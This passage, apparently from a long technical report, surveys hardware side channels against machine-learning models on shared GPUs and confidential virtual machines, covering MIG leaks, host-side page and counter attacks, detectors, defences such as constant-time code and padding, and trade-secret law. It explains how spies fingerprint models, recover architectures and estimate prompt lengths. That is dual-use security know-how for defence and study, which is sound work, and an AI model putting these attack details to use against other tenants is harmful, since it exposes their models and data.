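A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. Some kernels take longer than others, so the gaps between launches form a pattern that depends on the model.

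The researchers recorded 20 small language models 300 times each, with varying prompts, and trained a classifier on the recordings. It identified the model with an average F1 score of 94.28%, compared with about 5% for guessing.

The spy can also use these recordings to estimate the lengths of the prompt and the answer. The model uses fairly long kernels to process the prompt and many short ones to produce the answer, so the spy can see when the answer begins. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the time taken to produce the answer gave its exact length in 97.4% of cases. Prompt lengths were harder to measure because a few extra tokens add little time. The spy could distinguish them only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy, and the method hardly works for Llama 3.2 1B, which processes prompts too quickly.

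Some inputs also affect the launch pattern. An object detector does more work when a picture contains more objects, and the spy could tell light traffic from heavy traffic in 50 road-camera pictures with an F1 score of 83%. For a small mixture-of-experts model, the spy could tell which of 20 prompts of equal length the victim had used, with an F1 score of 99%. But the spy had already recorded the model processing those 20 prompts, so this result doesn't show that it could read an unknown prompt.

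These attacks work best when the model handles one request at a time. If it handles several together, the attacker may see the lengths of the answers but can't match each answer to its prompt. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent part of a GPU are likely to have light workloads. This is plausible, since a busy service would need more hardware.

A third customer on the same GPU adds noise, because the spy can't tell whose barriers caused a delay. The researchers measured this with a covert channel, which carried 1,570 bits per second when nobody else was using the GPU and 770 when two other programs were each launching 3,000 kernels per second. They didn't report how much this noise would reduce the accuracy of the attacks on language models.

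### Which GPUs have the barrier leak?

The H200 behaved like the H100. On the older A100 and A30, barriers also crossed between instances, but launching a kernel didn't trigger them. Two cooperating programs could therefore communicate, but a spy couldn't follow a neighbour's kernel launches. This made NVIDIA's second generation of MIG more exposed to this attack than its first. The results were the same on every driver version the researchers tried, the latest from July 2025.

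Gu and colleagues reported the leak to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report, asked on 25 July for a three-month delay before publication, and lifted that restriction on 13 October. The paper appeared at USENIX Security in August 2026.

NVIDIA gave the researchers no details of any fix for Hopper GPUs such as the H100. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate instances more strongly and so weaken the signal. The researchers did not test a Blackwell GPU, and a weaker signal may still be usable if the spy can take more measurements. They also reported the leak to AMD, whose MI300X can be divided in a similar way. AMD investigated and said it would advise customers to follow its existing guidance on side channels.

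### Other signals between instances

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023) found in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* that the first generation of MIG did not fully isolate instances. They shared the GPU's last-level translation buffer, even though each had its own part of the L2 cache. Each instance also has its own smaller translation buffers, which cover so much memory that most programs rarely need the shared one, so an attacker has to create competition for it deliberately.

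Two cooperating programs in separate instances on a commercial cloud sent 31,000 bits per second this way, with about 99.8% accuracy. The rate stayed above 25,000 while the GPU was also training neural networks. In a preliminary test without a cooperating victim, a spy correctly identified every time which of six AI frameworks a neighbour was using. Gu and colleagues note that this kind of spying works only while the victim is loading a model. They also report that NVIDIA says it has mitigated the leak on Hopper.

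MIG instances also share the PCIe link to the host. In *Veiled Pathways*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used competition for this link to get around MIG's isolation. The attack needs a victim that moves a lot of data between the GPU and main memory, for example because its model is too big for the GPU. A model that fits in its instance uses the link very little during inference.

PAGE404 uses the counters and driver that decide when to move memory pages on NVIDIA's GH200. The GPU has only 256 of these counters, shared by all its instances. Two cooperating programs could send about 8,500 bits per second by pushing each other's entries out of the counters, and about 8,100 by delaying each other's page moves. The second method succeeded in only about half the runs.

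Nazaraliyev and colleagues also tested whether a spy could train an attack on one machine and use it on another. They trained a classifier on a GH200 at CloudLab, a research facility, and used it on a GH200 rented from Lambda, which had different driver and software versions. The classifier correctly identified which of 20 language models was running in 72% of cases. That is well below its accuracy on a single machine but far above the 5% expected from guessing, so a spy may not need an exact copy of the victim's machine.

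The researchers could also estimate how many tokens a model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. But their model was very slow, taking about 39 seconds to produce 128 tokens, so that error corresponds to about 1.4 seconds. If a service produced 30 tokens per second and the spy's timing were no more precise, the error would be about 42 tokens.

The spy could also use the driver's delays to identify which of 25 CPU test programs a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 89%, even though the neighbour wasn't using the GPU. Nazaraliyev and colleagues attribute the delays to a lock that protects a process's record of its own memory. The lock doesn't fully explain the result because the spy and the victim were separate processes, and the exact cause is uncertain.

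In PAGE404, customers had separate containers but shared the host's driver, because NVIDIA doesn't support virtual GPUs on this kind of machine. The researchers suggest that giving each customer a separate driver might help. But *Migraine*, by Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida (2026), casts doubt on this. Nazaraliyev and colleagues describe it as an attack that works between MIG instances even when they belong to separate virtual GPUs. It uses page faults, which occur when a program needs a page of memory that isn't ready and the system has to step in. A spy can detect a neighbour's faults because they compete with the spy's own.

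These attacks use side channels and covert channels. None lets a customer read or change memory in another instance, so they don't breach memory isolation as the Rowhammer attack in GPUBreach does. They do contradict the broader claim that activity in one instance has no effect on the others.

### What confidential computing promises

MIG protects customers from one another, whereas confidential computing is meant to protect them from the operator too. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are trusted execution environments that cover a whole virtual machine. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for an attestation, which is hardware-signed evidence that the machine is genuine and runs the expected software.

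Intel, AMD and Arm explicitly exclude leaks through page tables and CPU caches from what their confidential virtual machines protect against, according to *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu and colleagues, 2025). They leave it to programmers to write software that doesn't leak in these ways. AMD has also said that SEV-SNP can't protect against every side channel.

GPUs don't remove the problem. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, explain that most designs for protecting a GPU run its driver in a protected area on the CPU. An operator who can't see inside the GPU may therefore still learn something from the driver.

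### Why the host can measure more than a neighbour

A neighbour has to infer the victim's activity from small delays, often through noise from other customers. The host schedules the victim's program, manages its memory and controls what else runs on the machine, so it can remove nearly all of that noise and choose the conditions under which it measures the victim.

The host can make a page of the victim program's memory temporarily unavailable. When the program next needs that page, the processor pauses it and notifies the host, which restores the page and lets the program continue. By repeating this, the host learns the order in which the program uses its pages, which are usually 4 kilobytes each. Intel TDX prevents the host from changing the page tables directly, but the host can get similar information by blocking and unblocking ranges of memory.

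This could expose a prompt. Suppose a protected program looks up each token in a table on the CPU, and each row holds 4,096 16-bit numbers. Each row then takes up 8 kilobytes, or two pages, so the sequence of pages accessed would show which tokens the program looked up. Unlike the attack by Gao and colleagues, this would not require the spy to share the model's file.

Unlike most neighbours, the host can also interrupt some protected programs after every instruction, reserve part of the CPU cache to remove noise, and read counters or encrypted memory. Spielman and colleagues relied on powers like these to recover weights, HyperTheft to recover working substitutes, and CIPHERSTEAL to recover pictures.

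### Counters on encrypted virtual machines

On AMD's encrypted virtual machines, the host can read performance counters that record the customer's activity. In *Protecting Confidential Virtual Machines from Hardware Performance Counter Side Channels*, Lou, Chen and colleagues showed how much these counters reveal by reading four of them from the host every millisecond for three seconds, without interfering with the virtual machine.

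| What the host tried to learn | Accuracy | Random guess |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 45 websites the customer opened | 98.57% | 2.2% |
| How many keys the customer pressed, from 0 to 9 | 95.48% | 10% |
| The sequence of layers in a neural network | 90.5% of layers | Not given |

The researchers trained and tested the last attack on the same 30 networks from PyTorch's library. The result shows that a host can recognise public designs inside an encrypted virtual machine, but not how well the host would reconstruct an unfamiliar one.

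Lou and colleagues also built a defence that a customer can run without the operator's help. It runs extra instructions inside the virtual machine to disturb the counters. This reduced the attacks' accuracy from over 90% to about 2%. Programs took about 3% longer, and CPU use rose by about 7%.

Lou and colleagues report that AMD considered leaks through counters trivial and didn't block them in hardware, whereas Intel designed TDX to keep a virtual machine's counters separate from the host. Zhang and colleagues say in the SNPeek paper that AMD now plans to protect both counters and ciphertexts on its Zen 5 processors. But when they updated the paper in December 2025, KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines, did not yet support either protection.

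### Measuring the leak before an attacker does

SNPeek is a free toolkit for finding leaks in programs that run on AMD's encrypted virtual machines. It records page accesses, cache use, counters and ciphertexts, then uses statistics and machine learning to estimate what a host could learn from them.

Its developers measure how much an attack improves on what the attacker could have guessed without it. Suppose 30% of all visits go to one website. An attacker who always names that site is right 30% of the time, so a side channel that raises this to 35% adds only five percentage points. This measure resembles balanced accuracy but accounts for the attacker's prior knowledge.

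The researchers tested privacy-protecting programs, including one that retrieves a database record without revealing which record the user wanted. Such a program can use oblivious memory, which hides the choice by making every request look alike. Even a careful version of this technique leaked, because the host could see which encrypted values had changed.

In another test, a program inside the encrypted virtual machine sent data to the host through a covert channel at 497,000 bits per second. At that rate, sending a 70-billion-weight model (1.12 trillion bits) would take about 26 days, compared with almost 23 years over the barrier channel between MIG instances. Such a program is a realistic danger for services that let outsiders run their own code on private data, as the service in this test did.

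### Recovering architectures from an enclave

Single-stepping can also reveal a network's architecture. Park, Kong and colleagues, in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, attacked networks inside Intel SGX by interrupting the program after almost every instruction and recording how long each one took.

A single instruction's time reveals little, because many instructions take about equally long. But each function in the AI software produces a characteristic sequence of times, and the functions reveal the model's layers, as in DeepRecon. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise the functions and then counted how often their loops ran. For example, if a loop runs once per filter, 64 repetitions mean the layer has 64 filters.

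They trained the attack on 300 randomly generated networks and tested it on 100 others for each of three AI libraries. It recovered an average of 97.3% of the architectural details for Darknet, 96.4% for TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% for ONNX Runtime. The details covered the types of layers and settings such as filter sizes. Some were harder to recover, such as the size of pooling windows in Darknet, which the attack got right only 71% of the time.

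This result is more general than recognising a network from a list, but the random networks all followed the same 24 templates as the training networks. The researchers also tested LeNet and VGG-7, two well-known designs that didn't follow those templates. They identified every layer type in both, but made a few mistakes in the settings.

The attack does not recover weights. It assumes that the host knows the AI library, its version and the size of the input pictures, and can run the model repeatedly. The researchers averaged 50 recordings of each victim on a desktop processor. A large language model would be much harder to attack this way because it executes far more instructions, mostly on a GPU, where this method doesn't apply.

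### Does NVIDIA's confidential mode work with MIG?

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its GPUs with Hopper. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA released drivers for protecting a single GPU in February 2024 and several GPUs together in February 2025. They also report that NVIDIA, in its white paper, says confidential mode disables the profiler and mitigates cache side channels. Disabling the profiler prevents a spy from reading barrier counts directly, but the timing attack doesn't need the profiler.

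The white paper also lists MIG with confidential mode as an official configuration, which would give each customer a protected part of a GPU. But NVIDIA had not released a driver for it when Gu and colleagues wrote their paper, so they tested MIG without confidential mode. Their attack shows that MIG instances on a Hopper GPU leak, but it doesn't show that the combined system has been broken.

It is unclear whether customers can currently share one NVIDIA GPU under confidential computing. NVIDIA advertises MIG on Hopper and Blackwell as "isolating each instance with confidential computing". But in a thread on its developer forum, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user points out that a newer white paper no longer mentions several customers sharing one GPU. Someone who has not tried it replies that the hardware might support it. A customer who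 needs this protection should ask the operator to demonstrate it, or rent a whole GPU.

Renting a whole GPU removes the leaks between instances, but not the contention in main memory that Song and colleagues measured. Encryption hides the data that a GPU writes there, but a neighbour can still notice the writes slowing down other programs.

### Which channels remain open?

The table covers leaks to other customers for the GPU measures, and leaks to the host for AMD's and Intel's protected areas. "Reduced" means a signal remains but is weaker or harder to use. Where nobody has tested a combination, the entry depends on which parts customers still share.

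| Measure | Channel | State |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | Evictions from the L2 cache | Closed, except when a program disconnects from the GPU |
| MIG | Shared translation buffer | Open on A100 and A30; reduced on Hopper, according to NVIDIA |
| MIG | Memory barriers | Open on H100 and H200; reduced on A100 and A30 and, according to NVIDIA, on Blackwell |
| MIG | Page moves and page faults | Open |
| MIG | PCIe link | Open, mainly for models that exchange a lot of data with the host |
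| MIG | Contention in main memory | Open, but untested |
| Whole GPU for each customer | L2 cache, translation buffer and barriers | Closed, if customers can't use one another's GPU memory |
| Whole GPU for each customer | Contention in main memory | Open; reduced by using separate memory controllers |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode on a whole GPU | GPU performance counters | Closed, according to NVIDIA |
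| NVIDIA's confidential mode on a whole GPU | Contention in main memory | Open, but untested |
| AMD SEV-SNP | Page accesses and CPU cache | Open |
| AMD SEV-SNP | CPU counters and ciphertexts | Open; AMD plans to close both on Zen 5 |
| Intel TDX | Page accesses and CPU cache | Open |
| Intel TDX | CPU counters and ciphertexts | Closed |
| Intel SGX | Timing of single instructions | Open |

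## Can an attack be detected or its signal removed?

Partitions and encryption leave several channels open, so operators and customers need other defences. They can monitor for programs that appear to be spying, or change the victim's software so that its timing and memory use reveal less. Researchers have built detectors that protect cryptographic keys or check GPU programs for tampering, but the detectors described below have not been tested against a program spying on a model.

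### Using the counters to catch a spy

An operator can read the performance counters of every customer on a machine. A monitoring program records their normal values and raises an alarm when they change suspiciously. A Prime+Probe spy program, for example, gets extra cache misses whenever the victim is active. The attack depends on those misses, so they are hard to avoid.

The first detectors compared counter values with recordings of known attacks, and attackers could escape them by reading the cache in a different order. *CloudRadar* (Zhang, Zhang and Lee, 2016) instead checks whether a neighbour's cache hits or misses jump when a customer's virtual machine starts a cryptographic program. It recognises the program's start by counting branch instructions every tenth of a millisecond.

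Suppose a neighbour had between 40 and 60 cache misses per millisecond in the five milliseconds before the program started, and between 350 and 420 in the five milliseconds after. The lowest count after the start is 290 above the highest count before it. If the threshold is 200, CloudRadar raises an alarm, and the operator can move the neighbour to another processor or server.

When CloudRadar compared one millisecond of activity before with one after, it wrongly flagged up to 20–30% of harmless programs, because some happened to change their activity at the same moment. With five milliseconds on each side, false alarms fell almost to zero, and it still detected every attack in the test within about five milliseconds. It slowed customers' programs by at most 5%, but occupied three processor cores full-time, or 9% of a 32-core server. Most processors can count only about six events at once,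 so CloudRadar has to check neighbours in turn and may miss an attack on a crowded machine.

The method suits a program that is usually idle and occasionally does something secret. A model that answers requests all day has few quiet periods for comparison. Some spy programs that target GPUs would also be hard to detect this way. For example, the one built by Kim and colleagues runs an empty loop to time its neighbour's turns, so it causes few cache misses.

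### Why rare attacks cause many false alarms

Suppose one time window in a million contains an attack, and a detector catches 99% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows. In 100 million windows, it would catch 99 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about a million harmless windows. The operator would therefore get about 10,000 false alarms for each true one.

If each window lasts 100 milliseconds, a single server would produce about 8,600 false alarms a day. Catching the last 1% of attacks would barely change the ratio of false alarms to real ones. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million for half the alarms to be real.

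An operator could wait for three alarms in a row before acting, but false alarms tend to cluster, because a harmless program that looks suspicious in one window usually looks suspicious in the next. If false alarms were independent, this rule would cut a 1% false alarm rate to one in a million. Daneshmand and colleagues rebuilt another team's counter-based detector and found that it flagged the gcc compiler 68.2% of the time. The compiler caused 25 times as many cache misses as a Flush+Reload attack.

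A detector that raises no false alarms in the laboratory can still raise many on a real server. If its true false-alarm rate were 0.3%, it would have about a 5% chance of raising none in 1,000 harmless tests, but on a real server it would raise about 3,000 per million windows.

### Why laboratory results may not carry over

*A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (Kosasih, 2023) reviewed 48 papers on detecting cache attacks with counters. Only eight had tested their detector against an attacker who tried to avoid it. Kosasih found two of the detectors online, requested the code for the other 46 and received it for 13, but only two detectors worked.

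Kosasih tested a detector by Payer, another by Depoix and Altmeyer, and a new one built for the study. Kosasih ran each one on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless programs. The table also shows how much each detector slowed a file-compression program.

| Detector | Attacks missed | Harmless programs flagged | Slowdown, any core | Slowdown, same core as the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payer | 13.9% | 0% | None | 1.1% |
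| Depoix and Altmeyer | 15.7% | 50% | 3.2% | 41.7% |
| Kosasih | 0% | 0% | 3.4% | 51.7% |

The last two columns show why published overheads can look small. On a lightly loaded machine, the operating system runs the detector on an idle core, where it doesn't slow other work. A cloud operator who sells every core has no idle core for the detector.

In *SoK*, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) got a perfect score with their own detector because the attacks were not disguised. They then built an attack into a harmless program. The attack still worked, but the program's counters showed no statistically significant change. They concluded that this kind of detection was not ready for real use.

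An attacker can also make detection harder by extracting less information at a time. Kosasih's review describes work on Intel's SGX in which the attacker learned as little as one bit each time the victim program ran, and existing detectors could catch this only with many false alarms. Models are well suited to this slow extraction because their architecture and weights stay the same from one request to the next.

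Even an attack that isn't disguised is harder to detect on some processors than on others. *Characterizing the Variance Envelope* (Kotha, 2026) measured Spectre, an attack that tricks a processor into running the wrong instructions ahead of time and then reads the result through the cache. During the attack, close to 100% of last-level cache reads missed on every processor. For ordinary programs, the median miss rate was 69% on an Intel chip and 92% on an AMD chip. An alarm set at 85% would be well above the typical Intel reading but would flag at least three quarters of normal readings on the AMD chip.

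Part of the reason is that chips organise their caches differently. On many Intel processors, removing data from the last-level cache also removes it from the cores' private caches, which has a large effect on the counters. Other designs don't do this, so the same attack produces different counts. Kotha deliberately used older processors without the latest security patches, so the exact figures won't apply to current servers, but moving a detector from one chip to another will probably still be a problem.

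Kotha's (2026) dissertation, *Securing Processors from Hardware Exploits*, describes a detector that adapts to a new processor using unlabelled readings from it, and reports that this takes about 85% less computing time than retraining. But the operator then has to be confident that nobody was attacking the machine in an unusual way while the detector was learning what to expect.

### Detection without the operator's help

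Cloud customers who can't read the host's counters can still detect some attacks by applying the attacker's methods to their own memory, as Daneshmand and colleagues showed at USENIX Security 2026.

The PDM software runs inside the customer's program. It reads a sensitive piece of memory, waits about 0.3 milliseconds and reads it again. A slow second read means something has pushed the data out of the cache, perhaps an attacker preparing to monitor it. PDM also removes the data from the cache and checks whether it comes back, which would suggest a Spectre attack. A small neural network combines these timings with measurements of how busy the machine is, so that ordinary heavy use by other programs doesn't trigger an alarm.

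On the researchers' own server, PDM detected at least 99.72% of attacks in each test, with false alarms in at most 0.13% of cases. On AWS Fargate, the figures were 98.63% and 0.83%. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run Prime+Probe on Fargate, where it might have disturbed other customers. This gap is important because Prime+Probe is the cache attack that still works when customers don't share memory pages.

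PDM deals with the base-rate problem by limiting the disruption false alarms cause. In 12 hours without a known attack, its first check was wrong only 0.02% of the time, but at about 100 decisions a second, that meant a false alarm every 50 seconds. Each alarm triggers a harmless response, such as loading extra data into the cache to confuse the spy. A slower, more accurate check then cancels the response or confirms the attack. Only a confirmed attack triggers a disruptive response, such as moving the program to another machine.

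In the tests, the extra loading raised the share of key bits that the spy got wrong from zero to between 46% and 51%, about what guessing would achieve. Against Spectre, PDM encrypts the threatened data in memory and decrypts it only when the program needs it. Cipherfix does this all the time, which made the cryptographic programs in the comparison take 172–341% longer. With PDM, they took at most about 3% longer when there was no attack, but one took 482% longer under constant attack, so an attacker could use the defence to slow the victim down.

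PDM was also better at detecting slow attacks. It began to miss Flush+Reload attacks only when they ran at least 128 times slower than normal, while the rebuilt counter-based detector missed all of them at 32 times slower.

To use PDM, a customer has to know which memory to watch. PDM can cover at most about 512 kilobytes, which is far too little for a large model's weights but might be enough for the few matrix-library functions that Yan and colleagues' spy watched. PDM doesn't detect attacks that leave the victim's cached data alone, such as those on translation buffers, and it doesn't run on a GPU.

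### Checking what a GPU runs

*ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses GPU performance counters to check whether a program is running as it should. It first records each kernel's counter readings during a trusted run. It then compares readings from later runs with these and raises an alarm after four mismatches in a row. Small marker functions before and after each kernel identify which readings belong to it.

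The checker caught 95% of runs in which an attacker had made a neural network skip a layer, with false alarms in 2% of normal runs. For attacks that redirected a program by overwriting its memory, the figures were 96% and 9%. It also detected Rowhammer and deliberate slowdowns. These attacks all interfere with the victim's work, but a spy who only measures delays may leave the victim's kernels and instruction counts unchanged, so the results are little evidence that the checker would detect eavesdropping.

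ShadowScope also needs access to the counters that NVIDIA closed to ordinary users because they leak information. Almusaddar and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the GPU does the checking itself, but operators can't buy a GPU with this feature. In a simulation based on the old GTX 480, the design slowed programs by 4.6% on average and a small image network by 9.2%.

### Doing the same work for every input

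Unlike detection, removing the signal works even if nobody notices the attack. Cryptographers remove it with constant-time code, in which the order of instructions and the memory addresses don't depend on the secret. The code's total running time can still vary for other reasons.

For instance, a program may have to choose between two numbers, a and b, according to a secret bit s. An ordinary program checks s and takes one of two branches, which a spy may be able to tell apart. A constant-time program calculates s × a + (1 − s) × b, which takes the same steps whether s is 1 or 0. If a is 7 and b is 4, the result is 7 when s is 1 and 4 when s is 0.

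Tables need constant-access code, which reads every row and keeps only the one required. This would hide the token look-ups that Gao and colleagues used to read conversations. If a model's table has 50,000 rows of 8 kilobytes each, reading it all takes about 400 megabytes of memory traffic per token, compared with 8 kilobytes for an ordinary look-up. At 100 gigabytes per second, that adds about 4 milliseconds to each token, or 12% for a service that produces 30 tokens a second.

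Some fixes would add much less overhead. For example, an exponential function that always performs the same steps would remove the signal that Spielman and colleagues used to recover weights.

Constant-time code doesn't hide a model's architecture, because larger layers still need more multiplications. It also doesn't hide when a model is busy or how long its answers are. On AMD's encrypted virtual machines, the host may still see whether a write changed an encrypted value. A program can prevent this by combining each value with a fresh random number before storing it, as Cipherfix does, but a neural network writes so many intermediate results that the overhead could be high.

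### Why machine-learning libraries rarely do this

A cryptographic key is short, and an attacker who recovers part of it may be able to work out the rest. The code that handles it is small, so a few specialists can check every branch and memory access. Researchers have been recovering keys through cache side channels since the early 2000s, which gave library developers a clear reason to accept slower code that protects against these attacks.

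Machine-learning libraries contain far more functions than cryptographic libraries, with separate versions for different chips, and users choose these libraries largely for speed. Many recent gains in speed come from skipping work, for example by running only a few experts or stopping at an early layer. Constant-time code would have to do the skipped work. Its benefit is also less obvious, because an attacker who learns a few hundred weights of a large model gains almost nothing.

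Matrix multiplication is usually close to constant-time, so developers could concentrate on the exceptions, such as exponentials, token tables and expert selection. This would be most worthwhile for models in trusted execution environments.

### Padding and disguised layers

Padding hides a quantity by rounding it up. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 500 needs 500,000 multiplications per input. Rounding its dimensions up to 1,024 and 512 adds about 5% to that, but would hardly mislead an attacker who knows that designers like round numbers. Making every layer 4,096 by 4,096 would hide the dimensions completely, but this layer would then need 34 times as many multiplications.

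The same trade-off applies to answers. A service that pads answers averaging 100 tokens to 500 tokens each does five times the work. Delaying the answer instead takes less computation and is enough against someone who times the replies, but a neighbour on the same hardware can still see when the computation ends. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, padding that hid an agent's approval setting more than doubled the time the circuits were active.

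A compiler can disguise layers with less extra computation by rearranging the work. It could split the layer above into one with 300 outputs and another with 200. The total is still 500,000 multiplications, but a spy who counts matrix multiplications finds two layers. The compiler could also add a layer that passes its 500 inputs through unchanged, which would mislead the spy further but add 250,000 multiplications.

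Such changes would spoil recordings that a spy had made with the normal version of a model. But if the compiler always made the same changes, the spy could use it to prepare new recordings, so the compiler would have to vary the changes for each customer. A spy who recovered the disguised architecture could also still train a network with it, even though it is clumsier than the original. The disguise doesn't hide users' inputs or the length of an answer.

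### Coarser clocks

Fast and slow reads in a cache attack often differ by less than a tenth of a microsecond. Web browsers therefore give scripts a less precise clock. If the clock moves only once per microsecond, a single read usually appears to take no time.

The spy can get around a coarse clock by adding up the delay over many reads. A real language model caused a delay of 6 nanoseconds in Song and colleagues' test, which adds up to 6 microseconds over 1,000 reads. Kosasih's master's thesis (2023) also showed how a program can carry out precise cache attacks with a coarse clock by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time.

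A spy may not need a clock. Qiu found 24 performance-counter events that can replace the clock in a form of Flush+Reload and six that can do so in Prime+Probe, but this fails where the operator has blocked access to the counters. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' attack on GPU caches also worked without a precise clock.

Coarser clocks protect least against slow signals. A victim's turn on a GPU can last more than a millisecond, and a long answer lasts several seconds, so rounding clock readings to the nearest microsecond hides neither. To hide them, an operator would have to make the clock so coarse that customers could no longer time their own programs.

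### Renting the whole machine

Renting a whole server removes every hardware channel that depends on another customer using the same machine, including channels nobody has discovered yet. Neither changing the software nor testing a detector can guarantee this.

The price of a dedicated server depends mostly on how busy the customer would keep it. For the small service that Shao and colleagues priced, a dedicated machine cost at least 13 times as much as a serverless platform. If a model needs only a fifth of a server and the rest stands idle, each request costs about five times as much as it would on a full server, but only about 11% more if the model needs 90%. Large language models often fill several GPUs, so their owners may already be paying for most of this protection.

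Renting a whole GPU costs less than renting a dedicated server, but customers still compete for main memory unless the operator also gives each one a separate memory controller. Even a dedicated server doesn't protect a model from the operator or from someone with a probe, and it doesn't stop leaks between users who share a key-value cache.

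## What do trade-secret and data-protection law ask of shared hardware?

Trade-secret law and data-protection law both require companies that run models on shared hardware to take precautions that suit the circumstances, but neither forbids sharing hardware. Courts decide whether a company took those precautions. The judgments most relevant to side channels concern aerial photographs of a chemical plant, a hacked tax agency and the creditors of a failed bank, so they apply to a shared GPU only by analogy.

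### When are weights a trade secret?

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions for a trade secret. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the field, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The US test is similar. The United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), amended by the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, requires that the owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret and that the information has economic value because others don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means.

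A company's unpublished weights can be secret and valuable. Weights that anyone can download can't be a trade secret, but the weights added by fine-tuning a public model on private records can be.

An architecture is harder to protect as a trade secret because its layers may all be familiar. The EU directive also protects the "precise configuration and assembly" of known parts, so ordinary layers can qualify if their arrangement is unusual, which rules out a standard ResNet-50. A company might argue that its choice of public model is a secret if competitors would gain from knowing it, but that argument would be harder to win because the directive excludes trivial information.

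Under both EU and US trade-secret law, a competitor who independently arrives at the same architecture as the owner may use it freely.

### Does renting a shared machine forfeit protection?

Winston & Strawn's guide *EU Trade Secrets Directive* notes that the directive doesn't list the steps that count as reasonable. The directive's preamble adds only that owners should take care to preserve a secret and monitor its use. In the US, a jury may decide whether an owner's steps were reasonable. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, repeats the words "reasonable measures".

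An owner who rents shared hardware has a good argument that security measures can be reasonable without being perfect. Many companies rent shared servers, and an owner who encrypts stored weights, limits staff access and chooses a provider that separates its customers has taken serious precautions. Renting a whole server would guard against someone copying a large language model's weights through a hardware side channel, which nobody has done.

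An opponent could reply that researchers have published attacks on model architectures since 2018 and that customers can rent whole GPUs. An owner who used Kubernetes time slicing to run valuable weights beside strangers' programs would also have ignored NVIDIA's warning about it.

What the law requires probably depends on both the secret and the form of sharing. Weights on a whole GPU or in a separate MIG instance should normally keep their protection, but an owner who used plain time slicing alongside strangers would have a weak case. Cost should matter too. Sharing would be harder to justify for an owner whose model nearly fills a server, since they could rent the rest cheaply, than for one whose model needs only a small part.

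The choice of hardware could matter even if nobody uses a side channel. If an employee copied the weights and took them to a competitor, the competitor could argue that they were never a trade secret because the owner ran them on a poorly isolated GPU. A court might well find that the GPU had nothing to do with the theft, but the owner would still have to answer the argument. EU courts must also consider the owner's protective measures when deciding before trial whether to order a suspected infringer to stop.

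### Espionage or reverse engineering?

Under the EU directive, a person acquires a trade secret unlawfully if they access or copy, without permission, files or objects that contain the secret or from which it can be deduced. A customer who reads a neighbour's leftover GPU memory fits this description fairly well. A customer who times reads of their own buffer doesn't, because they opened none of the neighbour's files and had permission to use the server. In that case, the neighbour would probably have to rely on the directive's broader rule against conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices".

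Reverse engineering is the best defence for someone accused of taking a trade secret through a side channel. The directive lets people observe, study, take apart or test a product that is publicly available or that they lawfully possess, unless they have a valid duty not to. Someone who buys a camera and holds an electromagnetic probe near its chip can rely on this defence, unless a valid contract forbids the probing.

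A co-tenant is in a weaker position because they have rented only part of a server, which doesn't include the neighbour's model. What they learned concerns someone else's program, even if they say they were only testing the server. If the model answers the public's questions, its owner has offered the public only those answers, without access to the machine that computes them, though the co-tenant might still call the model a publicly available product.

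US trade-secret law treats espionage "through electronic or other means" as an improper way to acquire a secret, but not reverse engineering. Deliberately placing a program on hardware shared with a victim to record the victim's activity looks more like espionage than reverse engineering. The secret's owner doesn't have to show that the spy used it, because knowingly acquiring it by improper means is enough.

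Customers can also misappropriate a trade secret without spying. Suppose an engineer profiling their own program happens to recognise another customer's secret design. Using that design could be misappropriation if the engineer knows that it is a trade secret and that they learned it by accident.

The table assumes that the information qualifies as a trade secret.

| What someone does | EU law | US law | How firm is the answer? |
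|---|---|---|---|
| Develops the same architecture independently | Lawful | Lawful | Settled |
| Probes a device they bought | Lawful unless a valid contract forbids it | Reverse engineering is not improper | Settled in principle |
| Reads a neighbour's leftover memory | Probably unauthorised access | Probably espionage | Strong argument |
| Times their own work to learn a neighbour's design | Probably contrary to honest practices | Probably espionage | Open to argument |
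| Uses a design knowing that someone stole it | Unlawful | Misappropriation | Settled |

### The photographs of an unfinished plant

The closest old case is *E. I. du Pont de Nemours & Co. v. Christopher*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1970. According to the opinion, DuPont was building a plant in Beaumont, Texas, to make methanol by a secret process. On 19 March 1969, when the plant had no roof yet, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over it and took 16 photographs for a client they refused to name. DuPont said an expert could work out the process from the pictures.

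The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, and neither trespassed nor betrayed anyone's trust. A co-tenant could offer a similar defence, having used only their own memory and an ordinary clock. The court rejected the Christophers' defence and held that a means of discovery can be improper even if it is otherwise legal. People may take a finished product apart or do their own research, but they may not avoid that work by taking the process from an owner who is reasonably protecting it.

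A model's owner would stress that the court refused to require "an impenetrable fortress". A roof over the building site would have been very expensive, and the court said that owners need not guard against methods of spying that they can't anticipate, detect or prevent. Renting a whole server to stop another tenant from timing memory reads seems very similar to building that roof.

The spy would quote other parts of the DuPont opinion. The judges accepted that owners may have to build "ordinary fences and roofs", and condemned taking a secret by devious means where defences "are not reasonably available". A law-review note, *Aerial Photography Is an Improper Means of Acquiring a Trade Secret*, states the ruling in this narrower form. Researchers have been publishing side-channel attacks for years, and an owner can defend against them by renting a whole GPU. DuPont's process was also exposed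 only during construction, while a model on shared hardware is exposed for as long as it runs there.

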